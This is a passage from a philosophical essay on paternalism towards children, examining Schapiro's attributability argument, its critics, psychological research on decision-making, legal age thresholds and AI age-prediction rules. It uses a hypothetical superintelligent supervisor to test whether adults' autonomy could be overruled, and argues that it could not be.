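In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro separates two things people may mean when they say that children lack reason. The proficiency argument is that children cannot make good choices, and the attributability argument is that they cannot make choices of their own, good or bad. She thinks that most defenders of paternalism towards children rely on the proficiency argument, and that many switch between the two without noticing.

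An appeal to proficiency will not persuade someone she calls a deep liberal, such as Howard Cohen, who argued in *Equal Rights for Children* (1980) that children should have the same rights as adults. Cohen accepts that children deliberate worse than adults. But adults also deliberate badly about complicated legal and financial matters, so they hire advisers, who have no right to force advice on them. Cohen would give children such advisers from a very young age. An adult who cannot read may refuse reading lessons, and on Cohen's view a child who lacks a skill is likewise entitled to help but free to refuse it.

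Schapiro traces this position to Kant's principle that one must never treat humanity, meaning a person's power of choice, merely as a means. On a weak reading, one may interfere with someone's choices to protect her interests. On a stricter reading, one may interfere only to develop her power of choice. Schapiro rejects both as too permissive, the stricter one because it would let some adults take charge of improving others. On her own reading, force, coercion and deception are wrong whatever good they do, because they take away a person's chance to accept or refuse what someone proposes. An act is paternalistic when it imposes a benefit instead of offering one.

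This principle becomes a problem for child-rearing as soon as a child has opinions of her own. Schapiro describes a father who lets his small daughter choose her pyjamas but will step in if she picks a thin pair on a cold night. Even if he never has to step in, his daughter's say is a privilege he can withdraw. If he did the same to his wife, she would rightly complain that he was treating her like a child.

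People also blame children differently from adults. Suppose a father's six-year-old daughter draws on his desk with a marker pen. He may make her apologise and clean it up, but he will be disappointed in her, whereas he would resent an adult who did it. He makes this allowance even if she knew better and could have stopped herself. This is good evidence that people have more than incompetence in mind when they treat someone as a child, because the girl was competent in this case.

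### When an action is not the person's own

Schapiro uses severe depression as a model for overruling someone without wronging her. A friend who normally enjoys her job becomes depressed and sets out to resign, and you fail to talk her out of it. Schapiro thinks that even a strict opponent of paternalism could allow something like offering her a lift to work and driving her instead to a place that usually cheers her up. The justification must be that depression has taken over the friend's deliberation, so that the decision is no longer truly hers, and not that resigning is a bad decision. You must be able to identify the impairment independently of whether you like her choice.

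She explains the idea by comparing actions with property. A thief can control a bicycle without owning it. Similarly, a person *produces* an action if her beliefs and desires cause it, but she is its *author* if she identifies with it, takes responsibility for it, and claims that others should treat it as representing her. A company director who takes responsibility for an employee's blunder is the author of something she did not produce. Schapiro claims that children, conversely, produce actions they do not yet fully author.

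The comparison with depression is weak because the friend, unlike the child, has an established outlook, so we can say that her resignation does not belong to her. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, asks how any desire could be alien to a child who has not yet established an identity. Schapiro says that the friend is no longer herself and the child is not yet herself. The depression example cannot explain the claim about the child, so Schapiro turns to Kant.

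### Kant's picture of growing up

On Kant's view, instinct gives an animal both its impulses and its way of responding to them. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. They cannot settle this by instinct, because instinct is what they are questioning, so they need principles of their own. A full person is someone who governs herself by such principles.

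An infant hardly steps back from her instincts at all. A toddler begins to demand reasons from herself and everyone else, and adults start to see her as someone with a mind of her own. Schapiro's answer to Franklin-Hall's question is therefore that what is alien to the child is the instinct that still largely governs her while she is becoming able to question it. This is plausible for a three-year-old in a rage, but harder to believe of a ten-year-old who wants to give up the piano.

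In the 1999 article, Schapiro makes the same point through Kant's political philosophy, as explained in *What is a child* by PLATO, an American organisation that promotes philosophy in schools. In a state of nature, people need settled answers to questions such as who owns what, but no common authority exists to settle them, so they have to form a state. Similarly, a child needs principles for choosing among her desires but has no established will to give any principle authority. Schapiro calls this a predicament because the child would need a settled will to decide her way out of it.

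A child gets out of this condition by forming a character, or "plan of life". An adult needs a basic structure that settles how far she will pursue her own desires and on what terms she will deal with other people, though she doesn't need a worked-out principle for every question. Children build this structure partly through play, by trying out different selves. A boy playing at being a ship's captain has to decide what a captain would care about and refuse to do, and while he plays, he speaks in a more coherent voice than his own. Schapiro thinks adolescents do something similar more earnestly. They identify intensely but provisionally with friends, celebrities, political movements and lovers because they are "in search of themselves".

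In 1999 Schapiro held that children gain authority over their lives one area at a time. She revised this four years later in response to an objection. When parents decide whether a boy may drive, the objection goes, they ask whether he is likely to crash, not whether a crash would be truly his own action. Schapiro replies that attributability, or whether his actions are truly his own, has already settled the prior question of whether adults are entitled to decide what freedoms he gets. Considering his proficiency then helps them decide well. She contrasts this entitlement with the power men once held over women, whose rights they were able to restrict but never entitled to grant at their discretion.

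### Why adults may take over, and on what terms

Schapiro has given up the explanation that children choose badly, which would have made it clear why adults should choose for them. She therefore needs another reason why rule by parents is better than rule by instinct, since a child ruled by her parents is no more self-governing than one ruled by instinct.

Schapiro answers that it isn't, unless adults make it better. They have to protect the child's interests, and because the child is already becoming able to govern herself, those interests include finishing that process. Adults' rule over her is not legitimate if it keeps her childish, even if it is kind. Schapiro also says that adults should, as far as possible, present a rule as a principle the child could one day adopt as her own, even if she cannot follow the reasoning yet. For example, they should say "because it isn't fair to your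 brother" rather than "because I'm tired of arguing."

The requirement gives her a further reason for preferring adults to instinct, since no set of reflexes could show a child what acting on a principle is like. She thinks only people who already govern themselves can do that, though she grants that hardwired responses could in principle keep children alive at least as well as parents do. She says adults may govern children only "on the condition that they act like adults."

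### A standard that fits the wrong people

Godwin objects that no version of the standard separates children from adults where Schapiro needs it to. If a child is anyone whom instinct still partly governs, then everyone is a child. Adults make many judgements quickly and without reflection, and often make major decisions because something feels right. In Lawrence Kohlberg's long study of moral reasoning, fewer than one adult in ten came to reason from principles beyond convention. But if an agent needs only some ordering of her impulses, then nearly everyone past early childhood qualifies. The table sets out these two readings and an intermediate one based on the plan of life.

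| What counts as a settled will | Children who have one | Adults who lack one |
|---|---|---|
| Some ordering of impulses | Nearly all but the youngest | Very few |
| A plan of life | Some, especially adolescents | A good many |
| Complete freedom from the rule of instinct | None | Everyone |

The middle row looks the most promising for Schapiro, but several critics describe adults who would fail it. PLATO points to people over 21 who have no such structure and people under 17 who have one, and asks whether people keep trying on selves all their lives. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, observes that "in search of themselves" describes many people in their twenties and many in a mid-life crisis, yet nobody proposes to appoint guardians for them.

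Schapiro's own example of keeping frightening facts from a child adds to the difficulty. She thinks adults may do this because the child's understanding of the facts would be determined by her instinct of self-preservation. She denies that adults can lose their right to the truth by being bad at weighing it. But a man of fifty who learns that he has cancer may be so frightened that, for a week, he cannot form a view of his own. Schapiro's reasoning about the child would have allowed his doctor to keep quiet, but she plainly thinks the doctor owed him the truth.

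Schapiro anticipated part of this. In her 1999 article, she concedes that nobody achieves full autonomy in Kant's sense, but holds that people must still apply the ideal to one another. She also refuses to say that children are just less cultivated adults, since that would not explain why adults must raise them whether they like it or not. She argues that a master craftsman is more than a very skilled apprentice, because "master" marks a status. Schroeder replies that the comparison works against her, because someone is a master by virtue of no longer having a master, which is a fact about his relationships rather than about how well formed he is.

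Godwin suspects that Schapiro designed her picture of the child to fit a practice she already wanted to defend, and reports that Schapiro confirmed this in correspondence. Schapiro asks what children would have to be like for ordinary child-rearing to be compatible with strict respect for persons, which is a legitimate and useful question. But her answer can justify the practice only if children are in fact like that.

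Schapiro's remaining defence is that she is justifying a practice, not each act within it. An adult who enrols in a course accepts that the teacher chooses the reading, even in a week when her own suggestion would have been better. Likewise, a few children whose wills settled early would not discredit paternalism over children as a practice. But children, as Schapiro admits, never agreed to it. When a practice is imposed on people without their consent, the assumption behind it has to be true of most of them, and a large share of children over about twelve seem to be exceptions.

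The boy in Re E is an awkward case for her. His religious commitment was intense, but he kept to it as an adult, so it does not look provisional. If the attributability argument gives the only acceptable ground for overruling anyone, then his transfusions were unjustified, though most people would accept them.

### Younger children and unreflective adults

Two other critics object to the argument. One considers what children can do, and the other what adults don't need.

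Amy Mullin (2014), in *Children, Paternalism and the Development of Autonomy*, warns against assuming that paternalism is naturally suited to child-rearing. She thinks adults should first try to understand what a particular child can do. Grill reports her argument that children under ten already have some autonomy in some areas. In her view, they have fairly stable commitments and goals, enough self-control to act on them, some understanding of which actions will help or hinder, and confidence that they can succeed. For example, an eight-year-old girl who has decided to stop eating meat, and who turns down a sausage at a birthday party although everyone else is having one, appears to meet all four conditions.

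Schapiro's earlier view could accommodate this girl by treating food, or at least meat, as an area in which she already speaks for herself. The revised view has more trouble, because it gives adults authority over children as a class and lets the adults decide how much of it to use. Her parents could then treat her vegetarianism as something they permit, but if it is already her own choice, the strict principle Schapiro began with forbids that.

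Judging autonomy one area at a time does not solve everything either. Schroeder's children could choose their own pyjamas at two, but even when they were older they chose badly whenever one was jealous of the other's colour. Being able to choose autonomously is different from doing so reliably. Schroeder suggests asking whether a particular choice was autonomous. That may be right, but the same question applies to adults, such as a man who has bought the same car as his neighbour, perhaps out of envy.

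Grill imagines an adult who is extremely unreflective and spontaneous. One interest absorbs him completely until another replaces it, with no pattern to the changes. He makes no long-term plans and doesn't realize that his choices shape who he is. He might have a personality disorder or some other condition that sets him apart from most adults. Grill holds that none of this would justify disregarding his will. If so, a similar lack of unity in a child cannot justify disregarding the child's will either.

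Schapiro could say that the man does have a character, since someone can endorse living impulsively. This works for a person who has thought about it and prefers not to plan, but Grill's man never has. She could also say that others should presume that any adult governs himself, even when a close look suggests otherwise, because adults who were allowed to judge one another's self-government would soon abuse that power. That is sensible, but it protects the man for a reason unconnected with authorship, and children might claim the same presumption.

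The example shows that a disorganised will still counts for something, though it may count for less than a unified one. If the man set off across a frozen lake because a bird on the far side had caught his eye, many people would stop him more readily than they would stop an experienced skater who had planned the crossing. Grill thinks that from about the age of seven, most children have a will that works in basically the same way as an adult's. On that view, anyone who overrules a nine-year-old is overriding her will and needs a reason good enough to outweigh it.

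### What restraint does to someone with a sense of herself

Franklin-Hall suggests a way to repair Schapiro's argument. Perhaps it matters that a small child has no conception of herself that she expresses through her actions, so she finds restraint frustrating but cannot find it demeaning. An adult does have such a conception, and someone who overrules her tells her that it does not count. Rosa Terlazzo makes the related claim that interference damages children's self-respect less than adults' because settling on life projects matters less to who children are.

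The suggestion improves on the original in one way, since it no longer requires a child's desires to be alien to her. It also explains why forcing a coat on a toddler seems so much less serious than forcing one on her grandfather. But it probably applies only to very young children. Schroeder notes that his four-year-old already dislikes being treated like a child, especially when his sister does it. A twelve-year-old whose parents read her diary for her own protection will justifiably feel humiliated.

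If "demeaning" describes what a person feels rather than what others do to her, a supervisor could avoid the harm by overruling adults in secret, or by bringing them up to expect it. Most people would think secrecy made things worse. The repair therefore requires that the treatment be demeaning whether or not she notices, because she has a view of how to live. That brings back Schapiro's question of who has such a view.

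### A cleverer onlooker changes nothing

The attributability argument handles the case of the superintelligent supervisor much better than the argument from incompetence does. Whether a person is the author of her actions depends on how she stands towards her own impulses and on the claims she makes on others, not on *s*, the ability of whoever might overrule her. A forty-year-old woman's decisions are no less her own when her supervisor is far wiser than she is.

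A supervisor also could not justify forcing adults to become more reflective by claiming to improve them. That justification would rely on the reading of Kant's principle that Schapiro rejects, under which some people may take charge of developing others' power of choice. Like men who once held power over women, the supervisor would be able to grant adults rights without being entitled to do so. How well adults choose would be irrelevant, because on Schapiro's view that question arises only once somebody has authority over them.

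A supervisor might still argue that Schapiro has misjudged which human beings are adults. It could cite research on decision-making, which Grill takes to show that people's preferences shift with time and context, often leaving it unclear what they want. Grill doubts that most adults have the unified perspective Schapiro attributes to them, and suggests that those who think they have one may be deceiving themselves. Sarah Conly, a philosopher who defends paternalism towards adults, concludes from similar findings that the usual respect for autonomy rests on a mistake. A supervisor whose own motives fitted together perfectly might see little difference between a child and an adult.

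This argument is the more dangerous one, and Schapiro's concession that nobody is fully autonomous makes it easier to make. But she has a good reply, because being the author of a choice brings responsibility for it. If a woman's refusal of surgery is not truly hers, then neither is her signature on a mortgage or her promise to a friend, and nobody may resent her for breaking those commitments. A supervisor that overruled her refusals while holding her to her contracts would be contradicting itself. It could avoid this by excusing all human beings from everything, as parents excuse a toddler, but few people tempted by its protection would accept that they were no more responsible for their marriages than a toddler is for its actions.

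A second reply is that someone who can step back from an impulse, take a position and answer for it to others is already making claims as the author of what she does. If her motives fitted together better, she would contradict herself less and regret fewer decisions, but that would only make her more proficient at governing herself. A supervisor that demands perfect unity has therefore gone back to the argument from proficiency, which Schapiro set out to replace.

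Both replies work only if the standard is low. Franklin-Hall reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that if agency is the basis of adults' equal standing, the threshold must be one that ordinary adults pass, in John Rawls's phrase "not at all stringent". But most adolescents would pass such a threshold, and so would many ten-year-olds. It is therefore very doubtful that Schapiro can find a single standard that protects adults from the supervisor and still leaves fifteen-year-olds under their parents' authority.

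The supervisor would keep some authority over adults in temporary trouble. It might notice depression, panic or mania sooner than friends would, and by Schapiro's reasoning it could interfere as much as the friend with the car may. But it would have to identify the impairment by something other than the decision, so it could not treat a refusal of surgery as a symptom. Because the impairment is a departure from the person's own normal state, the supervisor's authority would also end when she recovered, even if she then made the same decision again.

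### People who never had to settle anything

A low threshold for having a settled will does not protect people who fall below it from paternalism. If children grew up with a supervisor that settled every quarrel, removed every risk and always knew which of their enthusiasms would last, they would play, but they would never have to stop trying out selves and keep one. At forty they might still have no settled will, and Schapiro's first condition for ruling them would then hold.

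This differs from the loss of skill that worried Feinberg. A woman who has let the supervisor handle her money for twenty years may be bad at managing it and still know exactly what she stands for. She keeps all her authority under the attributability argument. The danger is to people who never formed a will, who would mainly be those born after the supervisor takes charge.

The supervisor fails Schapiro's second condition here. Its rule would be benevolent but infantilising, and she says such rule is not legitimate. The supervisor could not abandon people it had left so helpless, since instinct would rule them no better. It would have to keep protecting them while giving them real decisions to make and explaining the principles behind its own, and then withdraw as they became able to govern themselves.

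Her requirement about who may rule is another obstacle. A system that kept people safe and satisfied by responding to each situation in the most beneficial way would resemble the hardwired responses she imagines, though it would cover many more situations, and nobody could learn self-government from it. If it acted on principles and could explain them as principles, it might qualify as a teacher, but it would then have a teacher's obligations to its pupils.

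The permission to overrule a child depends on her present condition, so it covers a dying four-year-old who will never become an adult. Her parents should still give her reasons and let her decide what she can, because Schapiro wants adults to soften their rule for the sake of the present as well as the future. The permission would also last for life for someone who could never form a settled will. But the argument rules out keeping a person in that condition when she could leave it, so it rules out permanently supervising people who are capable of growing up, even if all of them are content.

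Schapiro says that adults should make "children's dependence our enemy". Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, thinks this gives childhood too little value of its own. She borrows a thought experiment from Samantha Brennan, in which a pill turns a child into an adult at once. To keep the comparison fair, Gheaus supposes that the person would exchange a reasonably good childhood for an equal number of reasonably good years in her prime. If childhood were only a predicament, taking the pill would be an easy decision. Gheaus thinks it would not be, because children are better than most adults at imagining very different worlds and at doing things for their own sake. On her view, they lose much of this ability as they grow up, so hurrying them into adulthood might wrong them.

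Her objection seems right about the pace. A supervisor might also use it to argue that dependence is good for people and that they should have more of it. But Gheaus also values adulthood in its own right, and holds that adults can enjoy many of the goods of childhood, though usually less fully. Adults who want more play can arrange it for themselves, and a supervisor that thinks they need more can suggest it.

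## Checking how children and adults actually decide

Both arguments so far rely on facts about children's minds. Their defenders say that children look less far ahead than adults, reason less well, give in more easily to impulse, or have no stable outlook of their own. Psychologists have tested all of these claims, though often with small samples and invented situations. They have also tested adults, which matters because a weakness in children can justify treating them differently only if most adults do not share it.

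### Looking ahead at three, four and five

Godwin relies on a picture test to show that even very young children can think about their future needs. Atance and Meltzoff (2005), in *My future self*, showed photographs of places such as a desert and a rocky stream to 54 children, 18 each at ages three, four and five. Each child pretended to be about to walk through the place and chose one of three things to take. For the stream, the choices were a pillow, toothpaste and sticking plasters, and the plasters were right because the child might slip and get hurt. In a second experiment, with another 54 children, one of the wrong items was associated with the scene, such as a fish for the stream. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

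| Age | Right choices, first experiment | Right choices, with a tempting wrong item | Right choices explained by a future state (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 61% | 35%, 44% |
| 4 | 91% | 75% | 62%, 40% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 71%, 59% |

Three-year-olds did much better than chance, so even young children have some ability to imagine future needs. But the ability was fragile, as ten of the 18 four-year-olds wanted to take the fish, compared with three of the five-year-olds. Godwin overstates the results in writing that nearly all the four- and five-year-olds explained their choices by anticipated future states.

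Atance and Meltzoff also distinguish anticipating a need from planning for it. A child may foresee that she will be thirsty without being able to organise a trip. Most of the children were White and middle-class, and the needs, such as hunger and cold, were familiar to all small children. A five-year-old who packs water for a walk has not shown that she can weigh a year of school against a job she might want at thirty. *Future Thinking in Young Children*, a review of such research, places the basic ability at age four or five, but adds that children sometimes have trouble predicting what they will want later, which is also true of adults.

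### Choosing a medical treatment

*The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982) is the best-known comparison of children's and adults' medical decisions. Weithorn and Campbell gave imaginary treatment choices to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. They asked, for example, what happens if a person taking insulin misses an injection (quoted in *Child's assent in research*). The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood and reasoned about the information less well, but the treatments they preferred were just as reasonable.

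The nine-year-olds chose sensibly, which is a problem for the argument from incompetence. There would have been little reason to overrule them if the only aim was to prevent bad outcomes. Someone who insists that a person must understand her choice could still have overruled them, but would have blocked a good decision.

American arguments about minors' rights have drawn heavily on the result for 14-year-olds, probably too heavily. Scott, Reppucci and Woolard (1995), in *Evaluating Adolescent Decision Making in Legal Contexts*, complain that advocates treated a handful of small studies as proof. Most of the subjects in those studies were White and middle-class, most of the choices were hypothetical, and the early researchers relied on Piaget's theory of stages, which few psychologists still accepted. Weithorn and Campbell tested about two dozen people at each age. Groups of that size can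 reveal a large difference but will often miss a moderate one, so finding no gap at 14 is only weak evidence that 14-year-olds decide as well as adults.

Other researchers have found some competence at younger ages, depending on what they asked of children. *Child's assent in research* lists a 1991 study of 163 people aged 5 to 21. Its researchers concluded that most five-year-olds can understand a simple experiment well enough to agree or refuse to take part. *Involvement and Autonomy of Minors in Medical Settings* describes a structured interview that covers understanding, appreciation of one's own situation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice. Researchers who used it concluded that children older than about 11.2 years may generally be competent to consent to research. Consenting to research differs from refusing a life-saving operation, and nobody had properly validated the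 treatment version of the interview for children.

A team led by Grisso (2003) gave a standard test of competence to stand trial to 927 adolescents and 466 young adults, including people in and out of detention in both groups. Those aged 15 and under did worse than the young adults and were more likely to be as impaired as people whom courts find incompetent. Adolescents were also more likely to make choices that complied with authority, for example about plea agreements. This tendency is a good reason to distrust a 14-year-old's guilty plea, but a much weaker reason to distrust her decision to defy her doctors. Even so, a child who refuses treatment, as the boy in Re E did, may be complying with their parents.

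### Calm reasoning and self-control

In abortion litigation before the US Supreme Court, the American Psychological Association argued that adolescents could decide as competently as adults. In a later case before the Court, it argued that they were too immature to deserve the death penalty. Steinberg and colleagues (2009) argued that both claims could be true, because the two kinds of decision depend on abilities that mature at different ages. They tested 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Scores on basic cognitive tests, such as memory for digits, reached adult levels by about 16, while impulse control, resistance to friends' influence and similar traits were still developing in early adulthood.

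Icenogle and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity only after 18. They recommend a lower age limit for decisions that people can think over calmly and a higher one for decisions strongly affected by excitement or pressure.

Critics of the 2009 study objected that its age pattern depended on how hard the tests were. If most 16-year-olds score near the maximum on an easy memory test, their memory will look fully developed, but a harder test might show it improving for another ten years. They thought different tests could even reverse the pattern, with self-control levelling off at 16 and reasoning developing well into adulthood. The larger sample does not remove this problem. Both studies also compared different people at each age instead of following the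 same people as they grew up.

If the pattern is real, it gives less support to paternalism than people often suppose. A 16-year-old uses the abilities that mature early when she discusses an operation with her doctor over several weeks, but she needs the ones that mature late when she decides at a party whether to get into a drunk friend's car. The boy in Re E was nearly 16, calm, and had weeks to think, so the studies give little support for overruling him. They give some support for restricting 19-year-olds in heated situations, though few people want the law to do that.

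Scott and colleagues had already proposed that researchers study "judgment" as well as competence, by which they mainly meant a person's attitude to risk, how much she cares about the near future compared with the distant one, and how much she wants the approval of friends and parents. They thought, correctly, that these are what worry judges. But tests of adult consent leave them out to protect people's freedom to decide according to their own values. Suppose a girl of 17 cares more about this summer with her friends than about her health at fifty. In an adult, the law would treat that as a preference. Counting it against the girl holds her to a test that adults never have to pass. Scott and colleagues do not recommend doing so; they aimed to describe what courts take into account.

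There is also reason to doubt the common belief that adolescents love danger. Franklin-Hall cites research suggesting that they are more averse to risk than young adults are.

### Moral principles and settled commitments

Tests of medical understanding do not measure whether someone has a settled will. The closest thing to a direct test is Anne Colby and Lawrence Kohlberg's twenty-year study of moral reasoning in a group of American boys. Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages. At the first two, people think about punishment and advantage. At stages three and four they appeal to other people's approval and to social rules, and at stages five and six to principles they could use to criticise those rules.

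Godwin reports that no subject reasoned at stage six, not even the college-educated 36-year-olds, and that the researchers eventually dropped the stage. Very few got beyond conventional moral reasoning, and by age 36 only 62% had reached stage four, which requires no more than a consistent respect for law and order. Because the subjects were all male and the scoring reflected Kohlberg's own philosophy, a low score may partly reflect a different way of thinking about morality. Still, the results support Godwin's objection that principled self-government is too high a standard for adulthood.

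In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, Kohlberg's own team accepted that people who want to treat everyone over 18 equally must adopt a minimal definition of the competence needed for moral personhood. Most people already reason conventionally before their teens, so most adolescents would meet a minimal definition too.

Adults' commitments are less stable than the argument from an unsettled will suggests. Godwin cites a Pew Forum survey in which about half of Americans had changed their religion, many more than once. More had done so as adults than as minors, although changes became much rarer as people aged. Changing religion does not show that someone's will was unsettled, since she may have held both faiths sincerely and had a reason for moving. But it would be odd to admire a 30-year-old for rethinking her beliefs and treat the same behaviour in a 16-year-old as proof that her beliefs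 were not yet her own.

### What adults get wrong

Franklin-Hall notes that adults judge probabilities badly and are poor at predicting how strongly and for how long they will feel something. Both failings affect medical decisions.

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years but carried a 10% risk of dying during or soon after the operation. Some people read that 90 patients in 100 survive the operation, and others read that 10 in 100 die. The two descriptions are equivalent, but 18% preferred radiation after reading about survival and 44% after reading about deaths. The wording influenced doctors as much as patients.

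Adults can misjudge how they will feel after a bad event. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be if they were refused tenure, meaning a permanent post, and they expected to be much less happy for several years. But academics who had been refused in the previous five years were nearly as happy as those who had succeeded. A patient of 42 deciding whether to have an infected foot amputated is making the same kind of forecast about a worse event, and could make the same mistake.

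Serious illness can make deciding even harder. In 2026, *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* reported that at least some patients consenting to treatment scored low for understanding and reasoning on the MacCAT-T, an interview designed for adults. A low score does not by itself mean that someone lacks capacity, and clearer explanations might have raised it. But doctors presumably accepted these patients' consent, and many would hesitate to accept a 15-year-old's on the same evidence.

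None of this puts most adults below a threshold of competence, because a person who is swayed by wording can still understand her options and weigh them. The lung cancer study also suggests that describing the options both ways before asking for a decision could remedy the problem without overruling anyone. A supervisor that noticed the mistake could do this with little effort.

### Averages and overlap

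Even a real difference between two groups' averages can be a poor guide to a particular person. Suppose, for illustration, that adults' scores on a test of decision-making form a bell curve, and that 15-year-olds' scores form an equally wide one with an average half a standard deviation lower. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) If we pick one adult and one 15-year-old at random, the 15-year-old will score higher about 36% of the time. How many people fail the test depends on where the passing score is set.

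| Threshold | Adults who fail | 15-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the adult average | 2% | 7% |
| One standard deviation below the adult average | 16% | 31% |
| The adult average | 50% | 69% |

At the lowest threshold, a 15-year-old is about three times as likely to fail as an adult, yet 93% of 15-year-olds pass. These averages justify checking adolescents more carefully and expecting to overrule them more often, but not presuming that any given adolescent is incompetent. A higher threshold would make that presumption more accurate, but it would also disqualify a large share of adults.

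Researchers disagree about how closely real abilities follow age. Franklin-Hall quotes the psychologist David Moshman, who knows of no kind of knowledge that is routine in adults but rare in adolescents, and who thinks age explains surprisingly little of the variation beyond 12. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022) gives evidence of a closer link. The study followed 141 young people between the ages of 11 and 18, measuring their self-restraint, risky choices and emotional processing. These scores predicted a person's age to within about ten months, with a correlation of 0.71.

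The estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with age, so they accounted for about half of the variation in age. That makes age a fairly good proxy for maturity during the years of fastest change, though the researchers combined the scores to predict age, which probably shows the link at its strongest. Looking grown-up was a worse guide, since boys in advanced puberty were less mature on these measures than other boys of the same age, with weaker self-restraint and more risk-taking.

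### Birthdays and individual assessment

Most law uses age anyway, because age is easy to check and hard to dispute. A shopkeeper can check a customer's date of birth but not their self-control. A fixed age also limits the power of officials, who might otherwise judge anybody incompetent whose choices they disliked.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child combines age with individual assessment. Article 12 gives a child's views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child", and Article 5 ties parents' authority to the child's evolving capacities. Neither specifies how mature a child must be before her view prevails. *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* describes Dutch law on medical treatment, which is more definite. Parents decide for children under 12. From 12 to 15, doctors need consent from both the parents and the child,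 if the child is competent. From 16, patients decide for themselves.

England's main alternative to a fixed age comes from the 1985 Gillick case. Victoria Gillick objected to official guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her. Lord Scarman held that parents lose the right to decide about a treatment once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what the doctor proposes. The test applies to each decision separately, so a girl might pass it for contraception and fail it for heart surgery.

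But Gillick does not give a competent child the same freedom as an adult. English courts later held that they may override a refusal even from a child who passes the test. The test can also be stricter than the one for adults, few of whom fully understand what a surgeon is about to do. The judge in Re E applied it this strictly, although adults do not have to imagine their deaths in detail before they may refuse a transfusion.

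The practical objection to individual assessment is that nobody does it very well. Hein, Troost and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?*, note that doctors have no standard way of assessing children. Some tools exist, including one for children of eight to twelve with asthma or diabetes, but their results don't always agree with other evidence. According to *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments* (2025), a Spanish team compared scores on its test of adolescents' moral reasoning with parents' and paediatricians' opinions of how mature the same patients were, and found no correlation, so the test and the opinions cannot both be good measures of maturity.

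Young patients also disagree about whether minors should make medical decisions alone. In 2025, *Involving Adolescents in Decision‐Making in Pediatric Organ Transplantation* reported interviews with 17 transplant patients in Switzerland. Seven thought that minors should never make medical decisions alone, and seven thought that understanding mattered more than age. Those who had taken part in decisions about their own care tended to place the age of competence somewhat below their own age.

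Franklin-Hall doubts that these difficulties justify using age as a proxy for competence. Liberals would not let the state restrict basic freedoms by race or sex because of a weak correlation, however convenient. Parents know their own children and can adjust, so they cannot plead ignorance. He also considers the defence that a late age of majority is deliberately cautious because it waits for the slowest normal developers, but this reverses the usual liberal burden of proof. Gerald Dworkin thought it better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. With the lowest threshold in the illustration above, an age limit restricts about fourteen competent 15-year-olds for every incompetent one.

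These objections seem right about serious personal decisions, such as refusing surgery, where a hospital has the time and staff to assess one patient. They are less convincing about cigarettes or driving, where individual assessment would cost more and a two-year wait does less harm. The superintelligent supervisor would have no such excuse for relying on age, because it could assess everyone accurately at little cost. If it applied a threshold standard honestly, it would have to free many 14-year-olds as well as take charge of a few adults.

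### Age rules in ChatGPT and Claude

AI companies already apply different rules to minors and adults, often without knowing which group a user belongs to. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as her stated age, how old the account is and what times of day she uses it. If it classifies her as a minor, her account gets extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and material that encourages extreme dieting. When the company is unsure, it applies the rules for minors. An adult whom the system misclassifies can regain full access by verifying her age, for example with a selfie.

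Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company's Claude models should behave. If an adult wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, but expects that Claude will sometimes talk to minors through other companies' products. If there are signs that a user is a child, Claude should adjust its answers, but it shouldn't jump to conclusions from weak evidence. This is close to Mill's position, which also makes an exception for children.

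Withholding a role play interferes with someone far less than forcing a transfusion on them, but the classification problem is similar. In a hypothetical example, a system checks a million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors. If it correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it puts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults under the younger rules. A third of the people under those rules are then adults, while 10,000 minors get the adult version. If the company adjusted the system so that it caught 98% of minors but flagged 15% of adults, only 2,000 minors would get the adult version, but 135,000 adults would be under the younger rules, more than the 98,000 minors there.

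These figures include only mistakes about age. A 16-year-old girl who handles difficult material better than most adults counts as correctly classified, and so does a 40-year-old man who handles it worse than most children. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain access by sending a selfie, but the girl cannot appeal on the grounds that she is mature, because the company checks only age.

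## Testing the argument from protecting interests

If adults leave a child to live on the streets with nobody in charge of her, they wrong her, even if she finds enough to eat. A competent adult is not wronged by having nobody in charge of him, but would be wronged if somebody took charge. Gheaus gives several examples of this kind in *Children's human rights*. For instance, adults violate a child's rights if they let her grow up illiterate, but an adult may choose never to study anything.

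The argument from protecting interests is based on what other people owe children, whereas the arguments from incompetence and from an unsettled will are based on what children lack. Its defenders hold that adults owe children protection of their interests, such as health, safety and education, and owe one another both this protection and respect for their choices.

### Two theories of rights

On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. A woman who has lent a friend £50 may insist on repayment or cancel the debt. But Gheaus notes that hardly anyone thinks a ten-year-old can release other people from their duty to feed her. A will theorist therefore has to say either that the child has no right to food or that somebody else exercises it for her. H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known defender, took the second view and held that adults should choose as the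 child would if she could.

On the interest theory, a person has a right when some part of her wellbeing is reason enough to put others under a duty. Babies clearly have such interests. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick therefore used children as a test case, arguing that the will theory must be false because children obviously have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Adults may have duties to protect children without the children having corresponding rights, or the adults who look after children may hold the rights. Hillel Steiner, who prefers the will theory, asks whether it matters who holds them.

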